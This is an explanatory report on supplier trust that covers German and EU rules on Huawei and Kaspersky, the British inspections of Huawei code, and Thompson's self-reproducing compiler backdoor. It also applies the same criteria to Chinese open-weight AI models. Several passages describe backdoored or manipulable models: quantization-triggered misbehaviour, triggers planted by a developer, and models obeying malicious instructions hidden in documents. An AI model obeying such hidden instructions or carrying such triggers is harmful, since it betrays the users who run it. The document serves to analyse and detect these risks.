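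The interior ministry eventually negotiated contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, which Interior Minister Nancy Faeser announced on July 11, 2024. The operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the two companies' critical management software in the access and transport networks, which connect phones and base stations to the core. Antennas and other hardware may stay. The arrangement is based on the assumption that whoever controls the management software controls the antennas, so a supplier that keeps only the hardware loses most of its power. The contracts also let the government avoid a formal ban, which Huawei could have challenged in court. Critics called the deadlines too generous.

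A new BSI Act took effect on December 6, 2025, as part of the German law implementing NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for critical sectors. Section 41 of the new act replaces section 9b of the old one. The Interior Ministry used to need the agreement of the other ministries concerned before it could forbid a component, but now it only has to consult them. It can also designate critical components in sectors beyond telecommunications. The new section appears to drop the advance notice and the declaration that section 9b required, so decisions would depend almost entirely on the ministry's own judgement.

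### The warning against Kaspersky

On March 15, 2022, nineteen days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BSI advised Germans to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It reported no flaw in the program. It argued that users have to trust the maker of antivirus software because the software has extensive rights on their computers and a permanent encrypted connection to the maker that they cannot inspect. A Russian maker might attack its customers willingly, under compulsion, or unknowingly if Russian hackers had broken into its systems.

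German law allowed the BSI to warn the public about security gaps in products. Kaspersky argued that its software had no such gap and that the agency had acted for political reasons. An administrative court in Cologne rejected its urgent application on April 1, and the higher administrative court in Münster dismissed its appeal on April 28. The Münster judges reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The law defines a security gap broadly, as any property of a program that outsiders could exploit to get into a system against its owner's will.
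2. Antivirus software always has such a property, because of its extensive rights.
3. Experts recommend it anyway, but only because they have a high degree of trust in its makers.
4. If that trust is no longer justified, the property is a security gap within the meaning of the law.
5. The BSI had sufficient grounds to doubt Kaspersky, given Russia's cyberattacks, its war and its power over Russian companies. Kaspersky's safeguards, such as moving some data processing to Switzerland, did not remove the doubt.

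On this reasoning, a program can become insecure without any change to its code, just as a flat with a sound lock becomes less secure when somebody untrustworthy gets the spare key. The American judges in 2018 had asked only whether Congress had punished Kaspersky. The Münster court went further and treated the maker's trustworthiness as part of the product's security. But it was reviewing a warning in a summary procedure, and a ban on private use would have needed a stronger justification. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear Kaspersky's complaint in June 2022 because the company had not yet gone through the ordinary courts.

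That August, Bayerischer Rundfunk and Der Spiegel reported on internal papers suggesting that the BSI had coordinated the warning closely with the Interior Ministry. Critics concluded that the agency had settled on the result before it had its technical reasons. This is embarrassing for the agency, but it does not refute the argument. The invasion changed how likely Russia was to misuse a Russian company, and the BSI was bound to discuss such a change with its ministry.

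### The revision of the Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the voluntary Toolbox with binding rules in a revised Cybersecurity Act (CSA2). The rules would extend beyond 5G to other critical sectors, including energy and transport.

The most disputed provision was Article 100, under which the Commission could designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, a law firm's analysis, describes the main criteria as non-technical. They included laws that make companies report software vulnerabilities to the state early, a lack of legal remedies, and hackers whom the state supports or tolerates. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* lists past cyberattacks attributed to the country among the factors the Commission would also have considered.

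Suppliers based in a designated country, or controlled from one, would generally have become high-risk suppliers. The Commission or a national authority would have checked where a supplier was established and who owned it, then let it respond to the preliminary findings, according to Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain*. A supplier could ask for an exemption if it clearly showed that it had dealt with the non-technical risks, which CMS thought would be hard. Operators that used banned components could face fines of up to 7% of annual turnover, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026).

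In late November 2026 the member states dropped the power to designate countries. Politico first reported this, and *ΕΕ* (2026), in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, gives more background. The governments feared that China would retaliate, and the Netherlands had asked for the consequences to be considered. The EU had also just reached an agreement with China on electric car imports.

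The act would still allow restrictions on individual companies, and Huawei could face them in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine parmi les pays* (2026). Officials would study non-technical risks from outside the EU in joint assessments of each sector. Some reports treated the change as final, but the act must still complete the legislative procedure, according to *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The European Parliament, which was still preparing its first-reading position in June, could try to restore the provision on naming risky states. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member who works on the bill, has already criticised its removal, telling Politico that the EU could lose geopolitical influence if it refused even to name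 such states.

### Discrimination, trade law and politics

Huawei mainly complains that Europe judges it by where it comes from. European officials reply that the same criteria apply to everyone and that a Chinese company could in principle pass. But a Chinese company cannot change Chinese law, and one that moved its headquarters would probably still have most of its engineers in China. Some of the criteria also fit favoured suppliers. Ericsson and Nokia have both manufactured in China, and American law lets the US government secretly demand foreigners' data from American companies. Yet no European government has publicly labelled an American equipment maker high-risk under the Toolbox. The best defence of the criteria is that they were always meant to be weighed together, with the home government's hostility counting heavily. That position is reasonable if a government states it openly,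 but the government can then no longer call the criteria neutral.

China has also argued that the proposal broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and intruded on EU member states' responsibility for national security, according to Clubic's *L’UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026). WTO members generally may not discriminate between suppliers from different member countries, but they may take measures they consider necessary to protect essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. In 2019 a WTO panel held that governments have wide discretion over what their security requires, but that judges may check whether an emergency exists. A permanent peacetime rule on suppliers is hard to justify under that exception. The United States can block an adverse ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has had no judges for years. The EU and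 China have both joined a substitute appeals procedure, so a Chinese complaint against the EU could end in a binding decision.

Huawei has had little success in national courts. Sweden excluded the company from 5G in October 2020 after advice from its security service and armed forces, and Swedish courts upheld the decision in 2021 and 2022. Huawei began an investment arbitration against Sweden in January 2022.

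China called the country designation "blatant protectionism" and trade policy presented as security. The NIS Cooperation Group's Toolbox gives this charge some support, since it lists preserving Europe's own 5G capacity among its objectives. European officials can answer that without its own suppliers, Europe would depend on others for critical equipment, which is a security risk. That is true, but the same argument would justify protecting almost any industry.

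The retreat in November suggests that politics also works in China's favour. If designating a country were purely a finding about security, the threat of tariffs on European goods would not change it. Tom De Cordier, a partner at CMS, told Politico that it was hard to imagine a more political decision than labelling a foreign state a structural threat. Governments may still privately believe that China is such a threat, but have decided that the consequences of putting this into law would be too serious. *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* (Kara, 2026) raises a different concern, about transparency and the rule of law for foreign companies. Judging companies one by one may help, because a company can contest claims about itself but could do little about a finding on the whole of China.

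### The criteria applied to an open-weight developer

No European state has published a formal assessment of an open-weight developer under these 5G criteria. The table applies each of the main European and German criteria to a Chinese model that a European company has downloaded and runs itself.

| Criterion | For a downloaded Chinese model |
|---|---|
| Ties to the government | Public records give a partial answer |
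| Home country's laws | Same answer as for Huawei |
| Ownership | Usually known |
| Other pressure, place of manufacture | Staff and training are mostly in China |
| Ability to keep supplying | Almost no meaning for the copy in use |
| Product quality | Anyone can test it, within limits |
| Security practices and supply chain | Mostly hidden |
| Past part in hostile acts | Allegations, but no public proof |
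| Fit with security policy | A political choice, as before |
| Declaration of trustworthiness | No contract to attach it to |
| Help with tests and prompt fixes | Help is seldom needed; nobody owes fixes |

The criteria on ties, law, ownership and pressure carry over best to AI models. Z.ai has taken money from state investment funds, while DeepSeek belongs mostly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also runs a hedge fund. Both are subject to Chinese law. For Huawei, such facts helped to forecast what Beijing might order while the equipment was in use. A later order cannot change a model file that a company has already downloaded, so if a state fund bought a large share of DeepSeek next year, that would be a reason to examine its next model more closely, but not its current one.

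A supplier's past conduct is still fair to consider. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, a claim outsiders cannot check. The White House accusation that Moonshot copied an American model has little to do with the safety of the people who run Moonshot's model, because copying a competitor is a commercial wrong.

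Supply matters much less than it did for telecom equipment, because the weights will keep working if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to deal with Europeans. A company depends on the developer only if it wants the next version.

The buyer of a model can test its quality for as long as it likes without asking permission, which in some ways leaves it better off than a phone company. But the member states also meant to judge how a supplier works and whom it relies on. A large model's supply chain includes text from an enormous number of web pages whose authors nobody vetted, and developers rarely let outsiders inspect their training. American developers would also do badly on these criteria.

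The German declaration of trustworthiness means almost nothing for a downloaded model such as DeepSeek's R1, because DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which disclaims every warranty. A German company could still ask DeepSeek for a declaration. An honest developer could promise that it had put in no hidden functions, but it could hardly vouch for its whole supply chain, and the company would have no contract under which to enforce the promise. The rule on fixing flaws promptly fails for a similar reason. If a user finds that the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents, DeepSeek has no obligation to fix it. The user can filter the documents, train the model further or replace it.

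It is also unclear who counts as the supplier. Under CSA2, control depends on ownership, and Alibaba does not own a French company that adapts Qwen and sells the result. A check of the French company might find nothing wrong, even though most of the training took place in China. Officials could instead treat the original weights as a component from Alibaba, but they would then have to trace models that developers have altered, merged and renamed, often without complete records.

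The Toolbox's focus on sensitive places is easier to apply to AI models. A country could keep high-risk models out of systems that control power stations but allow them for sorting public documents. The Münster court's reasoning fits this approach because it began with the extensive rights that antivirus software needs. A model has such rights only if its user connects it to tools that provide them. Even then, it lacks the permanent connection to its maker that worried the BSI, unless the user sets one up.

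A service hosted in China fits the criteria better, because the supplier has a continuing relationship with the user. European authorities have acted against DeepSeek's service under data-protection law. Italy's regulator blocked it in January 2025, and in June Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores.

The Czech cybersecurity agency came closer to the Toolbox's approach in July 2025, when it warned against DeepSeek's products because of the company's exposure to the Chinese state. It exempted open-source models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, provided their source code was fully open to inspection. That condition makes sense for ordinary software, but nobody can inspect a model's weights in the way the agency presumably had in mind.

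## Why source-code review did not restore trust

The Czech exemption assumes that outsiders can decide whether to trust a product once they can read its source code. Huawei and Kaspersky had already tried to win back customers this way. Huawei paid for a laboratory in England whose staff read its code under government supervision, and Kaspersky opened offices around the world where customers could read its antivirus code. Britain still ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2020, and the United States banned Kaspersky's software in 2024.

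### How the Banbury centre worked

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2019. All of them needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the British intelligence services hold. New recruits worked under escort until they had this clearance, which typically took six months. When the centre moved in 2018, British officials had to accept the new building as secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters had to accept it as a safe place for the company's source code.

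The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, decided which Huawei products mattered for national security. It drew up each year's evaluation programme with the phone companies and the Banbury staff, and aimed to have every relevant product examined at least once every two years. The inspectors completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019. They normally reported a fault to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a fault was dangerous enough to matter nationally, they could keep the details from Huawei while the phone companies protected themselves, and they did so in 2019.

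An Oversight Board began supervising the centre in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government and the phone companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, but it did not judge the technical work. The firm found mostly small lapses. In 2019, for instance, Huawei received three reports before the NCSC or the phone companies did.

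The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* described a more serious problem. During 2020, a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board linked this matter to uncertainty over a new telecoms security bill and insisted that no contract should restrict the NCSC in this way.

Huawei paid for its own inspection, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But the inspectors published some of the harshest criticism any telecom supplier has received, which is good evidence that Huawei did not control their conclusions.

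### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board could give "only limited assurance" of this, as quoted by the trade website Commsrisk. The inspectors had learned more about how Huawei made its software, though nothing new about its intentions. Among other problems, they found that Huawei did not properly control security-critical software from other companies, according to Capacity Media.

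The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gives the most detailed examples. To see whether Huawei was improving, the inspectors compared how two versions of its 4G base station software used OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt traffic. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL from four releases and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. When somebody discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, the manufacturer has to find and repair every copy, and Huawei could hardly have known where they all were. The newer version had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some of which dated from 2006.

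The inspectors then counted unsafe memory operations. In the C programming language, the standard function memcpy copies a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another without checking that they fit. An attacker who can choose the number can overwrite whatever lies next to the destination and may be able to take control of the machine. Safer versions also take the size of the destination and refuse to copy more than fits. Huawei had required its programmers to follow secure coding rules since 2013. But on a circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, the inspectors found more than 600 direct calls to unsafe copying functions of this type and more than 5,000 to safe ones, so about 11% were unsafe. For functions that copy text, the figure was 22%.

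Some calls that looked safe were also unsafe. The inspectors found definitions in the source code that gave the unsafe function memcpy a safe-sounding name. A programmer who used that name would supply the size of the destination, but the definition would discard it and call memcpy. The NCSC wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". A programmer could do this to pass an automatic check without rewriting old code, or to leave a vulnerability on purpose.

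In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines. An attacker could reach them from the customer's side of the network, and the phone companies had to take what the NCSC called extraordinary action. Huawei supplied a repair on time, but it included a new command that switched off the product's additional layers of protection. Out of context, the command looks very much like a backdoor, but the NCSC attributed it to a complete lack of security awareness.

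Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software. The NCSC replied that it had seen a budget but no credible plan, and repeated this criticism a year later. Huawei did repair faults when the inspectors pointed them out. Many of its circuit boards ran an old operating system in which all programs shared the same memory, so one flaw could compromise everything on the board. By the end of 2020 Huawei and the phone companies had dealt with about half of these boards, another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and 25% remained. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, but the oversight board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

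### What the NCSC said about the Chinese state

In 2019 and 2020 the NCSC wrote that it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". This judgment covers only the defects that the inspectors found, though supporters of Huawei have often treated it as an acquittal. The NCSC thought that these defects came from basic incompetence and that many attackers could exploit them. It did not claim that Huawei's equipment contained no backdoor, and in 2019 it could not have done so, because the inspectors could not yet show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. IT World Canada pointed out that the board also did not discuss whether Chinese law could force Huawei to help Beijing.

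Huawei's best reply came from Guo Ping, one of its rotating chairmen. In his response to the 2019 report, published by Huawei, he noted that the centre evaluated no other supplier. The centre found several hundred vulnerabilities a year in Huawei's equipment, but nobody knows how many 39 full-time inspectors would have found in equipment from Ericsson or Nokia. Some of the findings don't depend on a comparison, though. Huawei had broken its own coding rules and failed to keep track of what its products contained.

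Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after the United States tightened its sanctions that May, rather than as a direct result of these findings. The tighter sanctions made it harder for Huawei to use American technology in its chips, and the company had already begun to replace American parts. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some of the redesigned products, and advised phone companies to stop buying them. After a decade of work, British officials understood the old equipment's defects fairly well, but much of that knowledge would not apply to the new equipment.

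### Matching the code to the equipment

The Banbury inspectors read source code, but phone companies install binaries, so the inspectors needed proof, known as binary equivalence, that the installed program was built from the source code they had reviewed. In principle, they could obtain it by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the binary that Huawei had supplied. The two files could differ, since a compiler may, for example, record the time at which it ran, but the inspectors had to be able to explain every difference.

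The inspectors first tried to rebuild the installed programs from Huawei's source code in 2011 and failed. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the inspectors in Banbury only the parts of the code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised complete code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. The inspectors therefore spent roughly their first six years reviewing code that could not have produced the installed programs.

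They then found that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own software. Its build computers held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools gave different results from the same source code, or changed their output according to the machine's settings. Components with the same version number differed significantly from each other. In 2018 the inspectors managed to build one broadband product repeatably, but no British phone company could install that version because it depended on software they did not have. The NCSC doubted that continuing was worthwhile and advised Huawei to redesign its build process from scratch.

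Progress after that was limited. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) recorded that inspectors had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. The NCSC still described the work as a "bespoke project" because Huawei's ordinary build process did not routinely produce matching binaries. Huawei promised that, from December 2020, every official release of its network products sold in Britain would meet this standard. In June 2021 the Oversight Board reported that eight builds had met it during 2020, as the board had expected.

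Even if the shipped software had matched the reviewed source code exactly, that would have proved only that the inspectors had read the right code. The NCSC warned that a match gives no assurance of quality or security, since the source code itself can be full of vulnerabilities.

### Kaspersky's transparency programme

Eugene Kaspersky had already offered his company's source code for inspection when Homeland Security issued its directive against Kaspersky software in September 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *Homeland Security bans Kaspersky software amid Russian espionage concerns*. On October 23, less than six weeks after the directive, the company launched its Global Transparency Initiative, according to its later court challenge. The company promised an independent review of its source code and internal processes, and three centres, in the United States, Europe and Asia, where outsiders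 could examine its products (Fortune, 2017).

In May 2018 Kaspersky announced that it would move the storage and processing of many customers' data to Zurich. The data were mainly suspicious files that users' computers send in for analysis. The company told Fortune (2018) that an independent organisation would supervise the data there and that logs of all access would be available for review if concerns arose. Kaspersky says that by November 2020 the move covered users in Europe, North America and much of Asia and the Pacific.

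Kaspersky's move of its data infrastructure was smaller than the publicity suggested. The company wrote that it had moved "part of" the infrastructure. It later announced that its renewed security certificate for the systems that deliver suspicious files covered data centres in Zurich, Frankfurt, Toronto and Moscow. The Moscow centre may serve only customers in Russia and nearby countries. But as long as the company's engineers worked in Russia, the location of the servers mattered less than who could log in to them.

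By February 2023 the company had nine transparency centres, including one in Woburn, Massachusetts. By 2026 it listed 13, in cities such as Madrid, Singapore, Riyadh, Kigali and Bogotá, but none in the United States. A page in which Kaspersky described the centres in 2023 invited national cybersecurity agencies and business customers to examine:

- the source code of its main consumer product, its main business product and the control software for the business product
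- every version of these programs and of the antivirus updates
- the kinds of information that the products send to the company
- its records of how it develops and tests software, and the results of an outside audit

Visitors could also rebuild the programs from source and compare them with the published ones, which Huawei had struggled for years to make possible. According to Kaspersky (2022), one of the Big Four accounting firms examined the controls that protect its antivirus updates from tampering, and TÜV Austria, a certification company, checked its information security against an international standard. Such audits establish that a company has sensible procedures and follows them during the period under review.

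The review had weaknesses of its own. Kaspersky's staff guided the visitors, and the company could refuse a request. It also barred any intelligence or police agency able to carry out cyberattacks. On a plain reading, this kept out the NSA and GCHQ, which have some of the people best qualified to find a hidden function. The rule was sensible, since both agencies had studied antivirus software to exploit it, but the remaining visitors would have had a hard time finding such a function. At Banbury, dozens of specialists worked full-time for years with special tools and were still finding serious flaws in products they had already examined.

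American officials were not persuaded, mainly because the programme did not address their objection. In 2017 Homeland Security had cited the software's broad access to files and ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, according to Data Center Knowledge's *US Bans All Kaspersky Lab Products From Federal Agencies*. Kaspersky later offered the Commerce Department third-party verification of its products, software updates and detection rules, and complained in July 2024 that officials had snubbed the idea (The Register's *Kaspersky says Uncle Sam snubbed proposal to open up its code* (2024)). By then the department had rejected all the company's safeguards. The company can fairly complain that the published decision set no standard that a better review could have met, but its critics can answer that their concern was the FSB's power to give the company orders, which no code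 review could have changed.

### Four limits of review

The two programmes fell short for four reasons:

1. The code that reviewers read may not be the code that customers run.
2. The supplier changes the code after the review.
3. An ordinary flaw can serve as a backdoor for anybody who knows about it.
4. A review does not change who controls the supplier.

The mismatch between reviewed and installed code affected Huawei most, while Kaspersky's rebuilding service largely dealt with it. Both companies kept changing their products. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five very different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. Kaspersky's visitors could examine past updates, but the company could send out another the same day. The Banbury reports describe many flaws that an attacker could use, whoever was to blame for them. Neither company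 could change the laws of its home country.

Downloaded weights remove the first of these problems almost entirely. A laboratory in Tokyo, a ministry in Berlin and the developer in Hangzhou can hold exactly the same file and compare hashes to confirm it. A reviewer such as GCHQ needs neither the developer's permission nor a supervised room to examine it. The main exception is a model that somebody has altered since the review. Many people, for example, run copies whose weights a third party has rounded to save memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once the user has rounded it. Reviewers therefore need to test the version that people will actually run. Customers of a hosted model never see the file and have to trust the host about which version is in use.

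Changes after the review are not much of a problem either, because a self-hosted model stays the same. The results of a six-month review still apply to the model in use.

Flaws that work as backdoors are as much of a problem in AI models as they were in Huawei's code, and harder to repair. Some models tend to follow malicious instructions hidden in documents, and anyone who knows this can exploit it, just as anyone who knew of Huawei's memory errors could exploit those. An engineer can find the faulty line in Huawei's code, correct it, and check that the fault has gone. A model has no such line to correct, and training it further usually makes the bad behaviour rarer without removing it. If further training cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 1%, and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 100 times still has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100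 ≈ 0.63).

Huawei and its programmers knew their products far better than any attacker or customer could. Because anyone can search the full file of an open-weight model for flaws, its developer has less of a head start, unless it has planted a trigger that only it knows.

Reviewing a model also does nothing to change which government can give its developer orders.

### What published training data would add

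The Banbury inspectors had the source code but could not be sure the binary was built from it. Someone who reviews open weights has the exact file that runs, but no source code to help them understand it. The closest equivalent would be the training data, the training programs and their settings. No one could work out a model's behaviour just by reading these materials, but having them would help in several ways.

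Reviewers with access to the training data could search it for planted examples and test explanations of strange behaviour. CrowdStrike guessed that political training had made DeepSeek's R1 write worse code when a request mentioned Tibet. With enough computing power, an investigator could remove the political examples, retrain the model and see whether the effect disappeared. Published data can also show where a model's habits come from. The training data that Nvidia released for some of its Nemotron models include answers written by DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models. A buyer who avoids Chinese models could not have learned this from the weights.

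A few developers publish such materials, and have had their reviewable models in use by 2026:

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights in the largest version | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | 2023 | 12 billion | Published, though the original host later withdrew them |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | July 2025 | 3 billion | Published |
| Apertus | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion | Programs that let others rebuild the data |
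| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle | November 2025 | 32 billion | Published |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | About 32 billion | The part that Nvidia has the right to share |

All five developers also published the weights and at least much of the training code. The Allen Institute went further and released copies of Olmo 3 from different stages of its training.

Reviewers with access to a model's training data still cannot read all of it. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly ten trillion words, which would take one person about 76,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Reviewers have to rely on automatic searches, which find what the reviewers already know to look for, and an attacker would try to make planted text look ordinary.

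A dishonest developer could also publish a clean data set after training on a different one. To rule this out, reviewers would need something like binary equivalence for models, which would mean repeating the training and comparing the weights. For a large model this costs millions of dollars, and the weights would probably not match anyway. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the answer. In the usual computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) in the sixteenth decimal place. Thousands of processors may not add their results in the same order twice, and the tiny differences grow over a long training run. The inspectors at Banbury could accept two files that differed as long as they could explain why, but nobody can yet look at two slightly different sets of weights and explain what each difference does.

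Copies of the model saved during training reduce the computation needed for the check. A reviewer can start from one published copy, train on the published data up to the next, and compare the result with that copy. If the reviewer chooses a few stretches at random, the developer risks being caught lying about any stretch. The check is more likely to expose a large substitution in the data than a few hundred added documents, whose effect could be too small to distinguish from rounding differences.

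Most other developers of open-weight models, American as well as Chinese, have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data private. How they choose and clean the data is among their most valuable secrets, and the data usually include copyrighted work. The host of Pythia's data set took it offline in 2023 after complaints that it contained pirated books. A ministry that required published training data could use any of the models in the table, but the largest of them has 70 billion weights, compared with 2.78 trillion for the largest Chinese model. Such a model may be good enough for sorting documents or translating letters, but it would be clearly weaker at writing complex software.

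## Thompson's compiler backdoor and how it can be detected

When the Banbury inspectors tried to match Huawei's source code to the installed software, they had to rebuild the programs themselves. Anyone who does this relies on a compiler, usually one made by someone else. If the compiler adds harmful code, the rebuilt program will contain it too, however carefully people have read the source code.

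Two American air force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described this danger after testing the security of Multics, an early operating system, in 1972 and 1973. An attacker could have altered the binary of the system's core, but the change would have vanished the next time somebody recompiled it. Karger and Schell (1974) suggested in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* that an attacker could instead alter the compiler for PL/1, the language of most of the core, so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the core. Because the compiler was itself written in PL/1, the alteration could also copy itself into each new version of the compiler.

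They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler attacks, or less than $20,000, and added that a foreign agent would think little of spending several hundred times more. The idea took up only "a few lines" of their report, according to Multicians, a website on the history of Multics. Ken Thompson read them, forgot the report's title, and credited an "Unknown Air Force Document" when he made the idea famous.

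### The three stages of Thompson's lecture

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, began with a program that prints its own source code. This sounds impossible, because the program would seem to need a copy of itself, which would need another copy, and so on. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, which also works in English:

> Print the following phrase, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase, then print it again in quotation marks:"

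Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. Thompson wrote his version in C, the main language of Unix. It could also carry and reproduce any amount of extra text, which he needed later.

Next he showed how a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source code. The C compiler is written in C, so an older binary of the compiler has to translate each new version. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a control character with the code number 11. Suppose the compiler does not support \v yet. The old binary would reject the rule "for \v, produce \v" because it does not recognize the symbol. So the programmer first writes "for \v, produce 11", compiles the compiler and installs the new binary. That binary supports \v, so the programmer can now change the rule to "for \v, produce \v". The number 11 is no longer in the source code, but each binary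 passes it on to the next.

In the last stage Thompson passed on a backdoor the same way. He added two rules to the compiler:

- When compiling the login program, make it accept a secret password as well as the real one.
- When compiling the compiler, insert both of these rules, using the self-printing method.

The table follows the attack through two rebuilds.

| Step | What a reader of the compiler's source code sees | Compiler binary in use | Result |
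|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker adds both rules and compiles the compiler | Two suspicious rules | Clean | Backdoored compiler |
| The attacker installs the result and deletes the rules from the source code | Nothing unusual | Backdoored | No new binary |
| An administrator rebuilds the compiler | Nothing unusual | Backdoored | Backdoored compiler |
| The administrator rebuilds it again, to be safe | Nothing unusual | Backdoored | Backdoored compiler |
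| The administrator rebuilds the login program | Nothing unusual, there or in the login program's source code | Backdoored | Login program that accepts the secret password |

The rules are visible only in the first step, which the attacker can carry out in private. In each later rebuild, the compromised binary recognises the compiler's clean source code and puts the rules back as it compiles it.

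### The code from 1975

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson remarked that nobody had ever asked him for the backdoor's code. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, saw a video of the talk that September and asked him for it. Cox published the program with a commentary in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) and ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. The program has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script that prepares it. The file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975.

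The backdoor reads source code line by line and looks for exact pieces of text. When it finds the line in the login program that scrambles the typed password, it adds an instruction to also accept "codenih" as a password. If a programmer has the compiler display its intermediate text, the backdoor does nothing, so the added instruction doesn't appear there.

Cox built a clean compiler of 10,724 bytes and a backdoored one of 12,918. When he compiled the compiler's clean source code with the backdoored version, he again got a compiler of 12,918 bytes. He installed it, rebuilt it and the login program from clean source code, and logged in with full control of the machine by typing "codenih".

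Thompson had also tried the backdoor on another group at Bell Labs. He arranged for them to copy the compiler, and he altered their disassembler, a tool that turns binaries back into readable instructions, so that it would hide the change. David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, reports in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug added a byte to the program each time the compiler compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the backdoor stopped copying itself, though Thompson is not sure that they ever understood what they had found. A more careful attacker would have checked for such a bug. The page corrects Wheeler's 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which said that nobody ever detected the attack.

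### What the argument proves

Thompson showed with a working example that clean source code does not guarantee a clean binary, even if the user compiles the code. Source review alone therefore cannot rule out a backdoor. The visitors who rebuilt Kaspersky's programs at its transparency centres could have missed a backdoor inserted by the compiler if the company had supplied that compiler.

Compiling a compiler with itself and checking that the result stays the same does not detect the backdoor either. Many compiler developers use this test to catch ordinary mistakes, but a backdoored compiler passes it because it reproduces its backdoor. Refusing all binaries and compiling everything at home only moves the problem to the compiler used there.

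However, Thompson's moral, that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", goes further than his example, which shows only that one kind of check can fail. A specialist could still examine the compiler's binary with tools from an unconnected computer, though this would be slow for a large modern compiler. Thompson also did not show that such attacks are common. He worked at the laboratory where Unix was made, and his colleagues had good reason to accept a compiler from him.

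The attack can also fail by accident if somebody rewrites the line that the backdoor uses to recognise the program. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls this fragility but warns against relying on it, because an attacker can include many triggers and needs only a few to keep working.

A supplier that sends its customers only binaries does not need anything as elaborate as a trusting-trust attack, because it can put the harmful function directly into an update. The attack is most useful for targeting people who insist on building programs from source code, or for helping an outsider who has broken into a compiler maker keep that access.

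Thompson suggested in the subtitle of his lecture that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than any statement that it contains no backdoor. Governments that judge suppliers by their home country reason similarly, although they look at states more than at programmers. Wheeler instead argues that everybody has to trust strangers for food and housing, and that Thompson's attack was so troubling because nobody had a practical way to check independently. Who is right depends largely on whether such a check exists.

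### Diverse double-compiling

For about twenty years, most specialists thought there was no defence against Thompson's attack. In January 2006 Bruce Schneier could still write that "everyone knows that there's no defense", in a post that introduced Wheeler's 2005 paper to a wide audience (*Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Schneier on Security). The programmer Henry Spencer had sketched a defence in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions, and gave a formal proof in 2009.

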